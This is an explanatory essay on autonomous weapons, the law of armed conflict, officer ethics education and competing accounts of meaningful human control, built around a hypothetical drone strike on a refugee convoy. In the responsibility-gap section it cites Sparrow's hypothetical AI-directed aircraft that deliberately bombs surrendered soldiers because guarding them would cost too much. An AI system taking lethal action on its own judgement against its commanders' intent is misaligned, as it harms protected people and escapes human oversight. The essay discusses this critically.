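# Military Ethics Education and Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons

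## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and how officers learn ethics

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mainly guns and missiles that shoot down other missiles, and they are now buying or developing many more kinds. Military ethics education, given at officer academies and later in service, teaches what soldiers may do in war and why. Both subjects concern the officer who sends an autonomous weapon into action, because armed forces hold that officer responsible for the attack even when a machine picked the target. Many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but they disagree about what the phrase means.

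### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above comes almost word for word from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In the directive, selecting a target means identifying a particular object, person or group for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that a human operator has selected, but it may still search for possible targets, point them out, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end on its own.

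That person may choose a group as well as a single target. Under the department's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a selected group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile sent against the column on the north road is semi-autonomous, while one sent to look for any tanks of a certain model is autonomous.

Campaigners, journalists and many officers use another vocabulary for much the same idea. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches "in the loop"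 to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised autonomous weapons and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. The Department of Defense still counts a supervised weapon as autonomous because it needs no human input to attack.

The categories depend on the operator's role, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and not on how advanced the weapon is, so some quite old machines qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even a landmine is an autonomous weapon under the broad definition. The American directive, however, excludes mines in a separate clause.

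Governments have had reasons to prefer a narrower definition. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition so that it could say this. The ministry has since softened the wording. In 2026 the government experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty, agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. It stays close to the American definition but adds that the weapon can attack in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, because an interceptor built only to hit missiles can kill people when the wreckage lands on a town.

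The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, shares the broad definition. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors register something that fits a general target profile. According to an ICRC position paper (2026), the user therefore cannot determine beforehand who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. This probably matters more to an officer than the label, because the legal duties that go with an attack mostly require judging it beforehand.

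### A weapon that changes category

The labels are harder to apply to a real weapon such as C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery, Mortar), a US Army system that protects bases from incoming fire. The Army took it over from the Navy, whose ships carry the same gun, the Phalanx, as a last defence against missiles. Sensors detect the incoming round, an alarm gives soldiers a few seconds to take cover, and a six-barrelled gun fires hundreds of 20-millimetre shells to destroy the round in the air. In *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, Kenney (2012) describes a human operator certifying the target before the gun fires.

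Used like that, C-RAM is semi-autonomous and has a human in the loop. But the naval gun also has an automatic mode, in which the computer classifies an approaching object as a threat, fires at it and assesses whether it has been destroyed, without anyone pressing a button. If a crew runs C-RAM the same way with a sergeant at the console, ready to halt it, it is a supervised autonomous weapon. If the sergeant walks off, the human is out of the loop. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, uses C-RAM in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* to make the point that the same system fits all three categories, depending on how its crew uses it.

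The case is not much clearer if the sergeant stays. The Department of Defense's test for supervision is whether the operator can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. But a mortar round is in the air so briefly that the operator has only a few seconds to object. Whether that person is really "on the loop" depends as much on the person and the circumstances that day as on the equipment.

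Cox objects that both vocabularies measure only the amount of human involvement. He would also classify weapons by their purpose, by what autonomy contributes to how they work and by how programmers built their software. Purpose, at least, seems hard to leave out. A gun that fires by itself at mortar rounds raises different worries from one that fires by itself at people, even if neither has anyone in the loop.

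The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets on its own, and by some measures it is an autonomous weapon. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on every attack. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act. An officer therefore cannot look up a weapon's category once and rely on it afterwards, because the category may change with the weapon's mode and the orders in force.

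### The legal duties behind an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war and binds both sides, regardless of which is in the right. The main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but follows similar rules in its own doctrine. Three of these rules concern the attack itself, and a separate doctrine covers commanders' responsibility for what their subordinates do.

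**Distinction** is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians. A machine-gunner may fire at a lorry carrying shells to an enemy battery, but not at one carrying families out of a village. The rule also limits the choice of weapon, since the Protocol bans any means of combat that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military objective. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon able to rewrite its own programming in the field would fall under this ban, because nobody could predict its behaviour well enough.

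**Proportionality** bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander may not bring down a block of flats with thirty residents inside to kill one sniper, and must find another way or let the sniper go.

The law judges an attack by the civilian loss that the people who launched it could reasonably expect on the information they had. A strike that kills many civilians may therefore be lawful, and one that by luck kills nobody may be unlawful. Cox criticises the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, for leaving out the word "expected" in its 2021 report, which described attacks that "would cause" excessive loss, as if an attack could be judged by its result. With an autonomous weapon, somebody has to make the judgement at activation or earlier, by guessing which targets will turn up.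 The law also sets no number for "excessive", and Cox lists among the chief worries about these weapons whether a machine could make such a value judgement.

**Precautions in attack** are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, and giving warning where they can. An artillery officer who could hit a fuel depot at noon or at midnight should choose midnight if a market fills the street beside it by day. The duty continues after the order to fire. If it becomes clear that the target is civilian, or that the harm would be excessive, those in charge must cancel or suspend the attack, which they can do only while they still have a way to stop it.

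**Command responsibility** makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. A captain who hears that one of his platoons is shooting prisoners and does nothing is also liable for the next killings. (If he gives an unlawful order himself, he is directly liable without this doctrine.) The doctrine developed around human subordinates, who can commit crimes, unlike drones.

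Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. The case raises the question of whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area, on the assumption that these belonged to the formation. If they do, and the attack breaks the law, Just Security finds it unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the original target. The swarm is also hard to classify. It was semi-autonomous at launch, because a human had selected the target group, but it arguably became autonomous on the way without anyone deciding that it should.

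### What officer cadets learn

Cadets normally learn the legal rules in one course and the reasons for them in another. Syllabuses differ from country to country but share a recognisable core. The U.S. Naval Academy's ethics blog, *Just War Theory & Military Ethics*, sorts its articles under headings that include law and war, ethical theories, and character and the "warrior ethos", with a newer one for technology and AI. One would expect these headings in a course outline, although the blog is not itself a syllabus.

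Just war theory, the oldest part, is a tradition of argument about when a war is justified and how soldiers may fight it, running from Augustine and Thomas Aquinas to the American philosopher Michael Walzer. Its tests for going to war include a just cause, a legitimate authority and the failure of peaceful means. In the conduct of war, it holds soldiers to moral versions of distinction and proportionality, so cadets study both ideas as law and as ethics. Walzer treats the two questions separately. He argues that lieutenants, who do not choose the war, do no wrong by fighting in an unjust one as long as they follow the rules. Jeff McMahan, a British-based philosopher, argues instead that soldiers on the unjust side have no right to kill even enemy soldiers, who are only defending themselves. The dispute continues, and it gives cadets a reason to see that what is legal and what is right may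 differ.

Ethical reasoning is the more general part, and instructors usually teach it as three approaches. In one example, a patrol behind enemy lines runs into a shepherd who may well report the patrol.

- **Rule-based ethics**, associated with Immanuel Kant, starts from duties that hold whatever the result. Killing an unarmed man who has done nothing is wrong, even if letting him go puts the patrol in danger.
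- **Consequence-based ethics**, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form, compares the likely outcomes for everyone. That might seem to favour killing him, until one counts what the killing would do to the valley's attitude to the army, and how poor the patrol's guesses are.
- **Virtue ethics**, which goes back to Aristotle, asks what a person of good character would do, someone brave and just who keeps their head. It gives less of a verdict on the shepherd and more of an account of the sort of officer who could be trusted with the decision.

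The law is clear that he is a civilian and that the patrol may not kill him. The approaches offer a way to explain the rule and to think about cases it does not settle.

Many forces teach character as well as rules and methods of argument. One reason is that someone has to interpret terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", often a young officer with bad information. Another is that soldiers who commit crimes frequently know the rule they are breaking. They break it out of fear, exhaustion or anger over a dead friend, or because the rest of the platoon expects it, and another lecture on the Geneva Conventions is unlikely to help. A junior officer may also be far from anyone senior, and refusing an unlawful order takes courage as well as knowledge. Forces therefore adopt official lists of values, such as the US Army's seven, which include loyalty and personal courage. There are also efforts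 to train teachers, such as a Dutch course that prepares military instructors to teach ethics through the virtues. On Aristotle's account, people acquire virtues much as they acquire skills, by practice, so character education relies more on exercises, example and daily routine than on lectures.

Some psychologists object to this idea because they think people's conduct depends far more on the situation than on settled character. Military virtues can also serve bad ends. For example, the loyalty that holds a platoon together under fire can keep its members from reporting a murder.

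### Speed and lost contact

Most of this teaching assumes an officer who learns of a target, has at least a moment to think, and can say no. Some weapons act too fast to allow that moment. NAVSEA, the US Navy command that builds and maintains its ships, describes the close-in guns on warships as made for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times". Other weapons may have to work where no order can reach them. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, most of today's drones fall or drift off course once jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the operator. Armies at war therefore have an obvious motive to build drones that can continue without that link.

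An officer may then have to make most of the judgements before the attack, when deciding whether to activate the weapon, over what area and for how long. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that forces may need to run such weapons at human speed. It also argues that users must understand both the weapon and the surroundings in which they use it, and that armed forces should account for this in training. One can check against the evidence whether education can equip an officer to control a weapon that acts faster than the officer can, or that operates out of contact.

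## Philosophical arguments about what human control requires

Testing whether training gives officers control over a weapon requires a definition of control. Campaigners, defence analysts and philosophers have proposed competing definitions since 2013, and an imaginary case helps to show how they differ.

A rocket launcher on the back of a lorry has been firing on a brigade from a wooded valley. A captain in the brigade launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. She sets it to attack rocket launchers within a three-kilometre square for thirty minutes. Pictures from that morning show no civilians in the valley. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch, so she can no longer call the drone back. In the eighteenth minute, a convoy of lorries carrying families fleeing a nearby town turns into the valley, and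 the munition dives into one of them.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. The group was responding to two official statements. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had judged this legal so long as the control system applied the law properly. Article 36 objected that someone always sets some limits on an autonomous weapon's mission and that this alone is too little control, so it specified that control must be "meaningful". In a later briefing for members of parliament,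 Article 36 (2015) explained that a person must do more than press a button when a computer tells them to.

The group's test has three parts. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may cover several objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

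The captain took a positive action and will have to answer for the result, but she knew only about an empty valley. The strike on the convoy arguably needed its own judgement, which nobody made. So on this test she probably lost control at some point before the eighteenth minute, though it is hard to say exactly when. Article 36 accepts that users of some existing weapons, such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns, rely on understanding the sensors and limiting where and for how long the weapons operate, but it gives no maximum area or duration.

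The phrase spread quickly among diplomats, partly because its "constructive ambiguity", as the European Society of International Law's *Filling the Empty Box* calls it, allowed states that disagreed about a ban to support it. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack. The difference matters in the captain's case. She can fairly claim to have controlled the weapon system, since she chose it, launched it and limited where it could operate, but nobody controlled the attack on the lorry.

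### Informed decisions by trained people

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then steers the missile, yet hardly anyone thinks the pilot has lost control. Compare someone in a closed room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and whose button fires a weapon. That person acts, but knows nothing about the target or the consequences. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for a Washington think tank, conclude that control has three components:

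- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so that people can control its use effectively.

By this standard, the captain may well have kept control. If the morning's pictures were good enough to justify the launch, engineers had tested the munition against civilian lorries, and she knew how it behaved, the deaths resemble those of people who walk into a shell's impact area after it is fired. The standard also requires training, so she would have lacked control from the start if she had never learned that the software sometimes confuses covered lorries with launchers.

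Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign on the subject. The proposal would require full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since the catapult, and that nobody could ever recall a stone from a sling. This is a good argument against requiring an abort button on every weapon, but it seems weaker for the captain's weapon. A shell lands so soon after firing that the gunner's information is barely out of date, whereas a convoy could arrive during a half-hour flight. The longer the flight, the more the lack of a communications link matters to the duty to cancel an attack on civilians.

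Another dispute is whether human control adds anything to the law. On one view, it is only a way to ensure that people can use weapons lawfully. On what Horowitz and Scharre call the maximalist view, it is a further principle alongside distinction and proportionality, so an autonomous attack could obey every existing rule and still be wrong. Horowitz and Scharre take no side, although their components of meaningful human control fit the first view better.

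### Tracking and tracing

A more demanding account borrows from the debate about free will. The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for their actions, even though those actions have causes, if the process behind them meets two requirements. First, the process must respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason would have changed what the person did. An agoraphobic who cannot step into the street even to help a stranger in need fails this requirement. Second, the process must be the person's own rather than the product of brainwashing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) treat a weapon, its users and their procedures as one extended decision process and adapt both requirements to it.

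The first condition, which they call *tracking*, is that the whole system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Their test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks whether children are at the target, for example, if it would register children whenever they were there and would not register them when they were absent. A good record is not enough to pass this test. Researchers found that a program that reliably distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

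*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This person need not be in charge when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Likewise, the captain does not escape responsibility just because she could do nothing in the eighteenth minute.

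Whether her munition tracked the right reasons depends on what it would have done in other situations. If its software picks out any long vehicle with a warm engine, it does not distinguish a launcher from a lorry of refugees. In that case she lacked control even if no convoy came and the drone hit a real launcher, because the success was luck. But the system includes more than the drone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving driverless cars separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. On the same principle, the captain's brigade might have satisfied tracking with the same crude software if it had closed the valley road and posted soldiers at both ends, but it did neither.

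Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a more ordinary way that tracing could fail. Programmers who know the machine's limits assume that commanders will handle the moral questions, while commanders who accept responsibility overestimate the machine because they have had too little training. Although everyone means well, no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its effects. Better instruction for commanders could close this gap, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that it will be easy. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

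On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot spare civilians and still uses it for an unlawful attack keeps meaningful control, because the weapon acts in line with her reasons and she understands it. They accept this odd result and hold that control is necessary but not sufficient for decent conduct. An officer therefore also needs to learn which goals to pursue.

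Another difficulty, which Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, is that relevant reasons, once weighed, do not always favour one action. Suppose that the real launcher had parked beside the convoy. Two conscientious commanders might disagree about whether destroying it justified the risk to the families, without either being mistaken. It is then unclear what the munition should track. Someone would have to settle the matter with a rule in the software, and the captain might never learn that there had been a choice.

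### What the control is for

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, thinks that most of these accounts wrongly ask who should exert control, and when, before asking why anyone wants it. She identifies five purposes, and where the human belongs is different for each.

If the purpose of human control is safety, the human belongs wherever tests show that a person reduces mistakes, which might be nowhere in a very fast engagement. If it is responsibility, someone must be clearly assigned it, and even a somewhat arbitrary assignment may do. If it is the dignity of the people under attack, a human generally has to be the last link before the killing. If it is democratic consent, the people the system affects need some say. An institution may also want only the appearance of control, to keep public trust, and Davidovic leaves open whether that is a good reason.

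The captain therefore had control for some purposes but not for others. She met a basic version of the responsibility purpose, because everyone knows she is the person to ask about the launch. Judging her control for safety would require knowing whether crews with a working link actually stop such strikes. She failed on dignity at launch, before the convoy appeared. These purposes also call for different training. An operator whose task is safety mainly needs to know when not to trust the machine, while someone who will bear the blame needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about the machine.

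Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, are more optimistic about a single standard. They argue that the law of armed conflict, the need to assign responsibility and respect for dignity all support the same set of human duties. The convoy example suggests that they are only partly right. A well-informed person who launched the weapon could be held responsible, but there would still be no human at the last link.

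### From control to command

Other writers would drop the word "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the word assumes rather simple machines and a human who micromanages them, and that armed forces should speak of meaningful human command as machines take on more tasks. In mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, a commander states the aim, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve the aim instead of steering them.

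The analogy between a human subordinate and an autonomous weapon is attractive but strained. A lieutenant who receives a vague order can ask what it means, refuse it if it is criminal and stand trial for carrying it out badly, but a loitering munition can do none of these things. When Hepworth and colleagues compare machines with the principles of mission command, such as trust and disciplined initiative, they themselves answer "Yes and No" for several.

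In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a more concrete procedure, modeled on the advance care directives in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would prepare a similar "advance control directive" before sending an autonomous weapon out of contact. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and whether the manufacturer or the commander is responsible for each function. It would also require the weapon to keep records for later review.

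The preparation matters more than the signature. Commanders would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down a fast engagement until they could follow each step, and speed up a long, dull patrol until something happened. Devitt wants them to learn probabilistic reasoning, the machine's logic and halting conditions, and how to think through complicated hypothetical cases. She suspects that this suits a temperament more patient with detail and less reliant on courage under fire than the traditional one.

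Under such a directive, the captain might have rehearsed the arrival of a convoy and set the munition to break off whenever it detected several vehicles moving together, an instruction that would have worked without a radio link. If she had signed a standard form without rehearsing anything, or if her staff had kept awkward facts from her, Devitt would not count her as properly in command. If nobody could have foreseen traffic in that valley, she would not be to blame, since Devitt holds that people are morally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen.

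Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Much of the evidence from health care suggests that advance directives do little for the outcomes that matter, because real illness seldom follows the scenarios in the form. War is unlikely to follow planned scenarios any more closely. She replies that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions and that, unlike a patient, a machine will not change its mind. This helps only where the surroundings are also restricted, as with a torpedo in open water. Events in a valley with a public road through it are harder to predict, as they are in health care.

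### What training could have cured

The captain's case could have gone wrong in several ways, and education bears on only some of them.

| Failure | Account on which it removes control | Could training cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The captain relied on old pictures of a busy road | Article 36; Horowitz and Scharre | Yes. She could learn to ask for fresh pictures or set a shorter time |
| She overestimated the recognition software | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracing) | Yes, if the instructors know its limits |
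| The software could not tell lorries from launchers | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracking) | No, though training could teach her not to use it there |
| She signed a directive without rehearsing it | Devitt | Yes, given time and a realistic simulator |
| No person chose that lorry as a target | Davidovic, where the purpose is dignity | No |

### The responsibility gap

So far it has seemed possible, at least in principle, to find somebody responsible for the convoy. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that with more advanced weapons this will become impossible. He imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms, and it does so deliberately, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument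 runs as follows:

1. Fighting justly requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in a war. Without that, Sparrow thinks, we treat our enemies "like vermin".
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers about the risk, and a system that learns from experience will do things that they could neither predict nor control. Parents do not answer for their grown-up children.
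3. The commander is not responsible either. Her orders influence what the machine does without determining it, so it would be unfair to punish her for its choice.
4. The machine cannot be responsible. Responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment implies suffering. A machine that could suffer in a way that mattered morally would be a person, and sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose.
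5. Nobody else is left, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to bear the blame themselves. He expects such weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Requiring a human to approve each shot would avoid the problem only for a while, because battles are getting faster, radio links are vulnerable, and a pilot may depend on a computer's assessment of the situation anyway.

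The argument does not yet apply to the captain, because her munition, which mistook a lorry for a launcher, had no reasons of its own. Sparrow treats existing autonomous weapons like long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk of a stray shell and are responsible for it.

Critics attack several of the premises. One objection to the third is that an officer who releases a weapon she cannot predict is responsible for that choice. This seems right if she knew of the danger, but less so if the weapon's excellent record gave her good reason to trust it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, as a sort of "blank check". Volunteering removes much of the unfairness, but a person can agree to take the blame without being at fault, as a father does when he pays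 his son's fine. Patrick Taylor Smith, in the essay collection *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023), argues for collective responsibility, which suits a weapon that hundreds of people helped to build and deploy. It may satisfy the victims' families less if no individual has to explain anything to them.

Another reply is to reject the first premise. Societies allow engineers to build things that occasionally kill people without anyone being at fault, as long as regulators keep the failure rate low and the risk is fair to impose. The same might hold for weapons. Sparrow concedes that blameless accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find a responsible person. The disagreement is then largely about how often no responsible person could be found, which depends on machines that did not exist when he wrote. For weapons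 like the captain's, the gap between careful programmers and overconfident commanders looks like the more pressing problem.

### Being killed by a machine

The dignity objection holds that killing with an autonomous weapon wrongs the victim, even if the victim is an enemy soldier, the weapon is accurate, and someone can be blamed for the death. Its first premise is that people have a dignity that a killer must respect even in a lawful war. The second is that respecting it requires someone who understands that the target is a person and decides, for a reason, to kill that person anyway. The third is that a machine cannot understand this and that, with an autonomous weapon, no human decides about the individual. On this view, the captain's launch would have been wrong even if the munition had killed only the launcher's crew.

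Leonard Kahn, in the same collection, finds three obstacles to a ban based on dignity. First, the idea of dignity is disputed and hard to apply. Second, supporters of a ban have not agreed on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapons have and that always violates dignity. Third, an absolute prohibition seems implausible where limited use would serve a good cause. The second is probably the most serious. A gunner who fires at a map reference does not consider the people there individually, yet few would say that artillery inherently violates dignity. A defender of the ban could answer that the gunner at least chose the place and the moment. But the captain chose a place and a half-hour, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

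Kahn proposes a minimum standard instead. In a just war, an attack respects dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from others, does not target non-combatants and keeps incidental harm to them as small as possible. An autonomous weapon meets the standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, though Kahn leaves open whether any weapon can. The attack on the convoy clearly did not meet the standard. But the standard resembles the law of armed conflict, and anyone who believes dignity demands more than the law will think Kahn is describing lawful conduct rather than respect for dignity.

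### Machines without fear or anger

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who set it out at length in a 2009 book. He argued that a machine feels none of the fear or anger behind many soldiers' crimes, and that it can wait until it is sure because it need not shoot first to protect itself. Engineers could also build the legal rules into its software. If its sensors and judgement were good enough, it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and armed forces would have a moral reason to use it. Arkin presented this as a research goal and did not think the machines of the time had reached it.

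The premise about soldiers is plausible. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, also start from the stress, time pressure and poor information under which people make decisions in armed conflict, and expect machines to ease some of these problems. They also discuss the reverse case, in which AI systems control humans. One could imagine a rifle that locks when its camera detects a child. Stress would not affect the lock, and the machine would not select anyone to kill.

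Calm alone does not support the conclusion, however. Fear did not cause the attack on the convoy. The munition misidentified a lorry, and it would have made the same mistake with the next one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged in 2018 that robots could not yet distinguish civilians from civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting, let alone weigh proportionality. Machines have improved a great deal since, so that judgement needs fresh evidence. Emotions can also restrain soldiers, some of whom have held fire out of pity when the rules allowed them to shoot. Keeping soldiers out of danger does not require autonomy, because the pilot of a remote-controlled drone is also safe. Autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with a person at a safe distance using the best available tools, who may still be angry but has much less to fear.

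Article 36 raises another objection, which better sensors would not resolve. It argues that the proportionality rule has no exact threshold, and that the law gets its force from people who are free to break it and repeatedly choose not to. A machine that only computes an answer makes no such choice. Reasonable people differ on how much weight this objection deserves if the machine would save lives, and a family in the convoy might care more about the error rate.

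### Losing the skill

People who remain in charge of autonomous weapons need moral judgement, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that these weapons could weaken it, a process she calls moral deskilling. Like Aristotle, she thinks that such judgement comes only from practice in real situations, with feedback. If machines take over the decisions in which soldiers now learn restraint, fewer soldiers will develop it, just as machinists lost their craft when factories automated the lathe. Supervising a machine does not avoid the problem, because supervisors must learn to make good decisions before they can recognise bad ones. A future captain who has spent ten years watching a screen with nothing to decide may lack the caution that a captain today may have learned on patrol.

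The best reply to the worry about deskilling is that the institution, rather than the machine, is to blame. In *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, Sigurd Hovd argues that professional roles and institutional structures partly make military virtues what they are, and are therefore the most likely source of deskilling. An army that noticed the danger could rotate officers through jobs that demand judgement, or have them decide simulated cases before they see the machine's answer. Simulation might even give officers more practice than their predecessors had, since few officers in peacetime have practised life-and-death decisions. Vallor herself accepts that technology can build moral skill as well as erode it. But the reply assumes that simulated decisions exercise the same skill as real ones, even though officers know that nobody will die in a simulation.

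### Control at machine speed

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that better training would be enough, because the way the machines work may make control impossible. To control something, a person must understand the situation, have time to think and be able to judge independently. Intelligent weapon systems interfere with all three at once. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a paper about road traffic that draws on her work, lists the limited knowledge that a system gives its operator, the short time for a decision and the biases that come from how the system presents information. These biases include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Armed forces use intelligent weapon systems largely because people cannot process the data fast enough, so it is odd to expect the same people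 to check the results. Schwarz also thinks that people who work inside these systems come to see the world in the systems' terms, as a flow of targets to process.

Devitt's directives are one way to answer her. Even if nobody can deliberate during the engagement, people can deliberate beforehand. Horowitz and Scharre could add that at least thirty countries own human-supervised defences like C-RAM, which people control by setting the rules, switching the system on and watching over it.

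This works best where the surroundings are predictable. A warship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea will seldom encounter civilians. The captain's box contained a public road, and the convoy appeared after the time for deliberation had ended. Speed was not her problem, since twelve minutes remained, and a working link and an alert operator might have saved the convoy. Schwarz's argument is therefore strongest against fast weapons in crowded places, where the sensible response may be to slow the weapon down or not use it. An officer would need to learn to recognise such places, which is less demanding than learning to outthink the machine.

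### Where argument runs out

Several of these disputes depend on empirical facts. If the purpose of control is safety, researchers would have to compare the errors made when a crew can abort an attack with those the same weapon makes alone. If the danger is that commanders overestimate their machines, researchers could ask trained officers to predict what a weapon will do and then check their predictions. Vallor and Devitt disagree, in effect, about how far judgement learned in a simulator carries over to the field, and researchers would learn more about this by following up former students than by proposing another definition.

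Evidence would not settle every question about human control. "Adequate" information and "sufficient" responsiveness have no agreed cut-off, and *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, finds no consensus on the threshold. A test could show that a munition misidentifies one lorry in five hundred, but someone would still have to decide whether a captain may launch it over a road. A person who believes that no machine should ever select a human being to kill would still object if the error rate fell to one in a million.

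## What national policies and the Geneva talks demand of commanders

Officials who buy weapons and write orders need a working standard, even though nobody has settled how much human control is enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has had one since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The directive assigns specific duties to named offices, including some for training, and from these one can infer what an American officer with an autonomous weapon should be able to do. British and Australian policy is looser, and the states that met in Geneva in November 2026 have yet to agree on any rules.

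### Two versions of the American directive

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 version, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the directive told developers which uses of autonomy they could pursue in the ordinary way and which needed a decision from senior officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* quotes its stated aim, which was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive listed human error, lost communications, coding mistakes and enemy hacking among the possible causes. In Davidovic's terms, its main purpose was safety. It offered much less to anyone concerned with the dignity of the person under attack.

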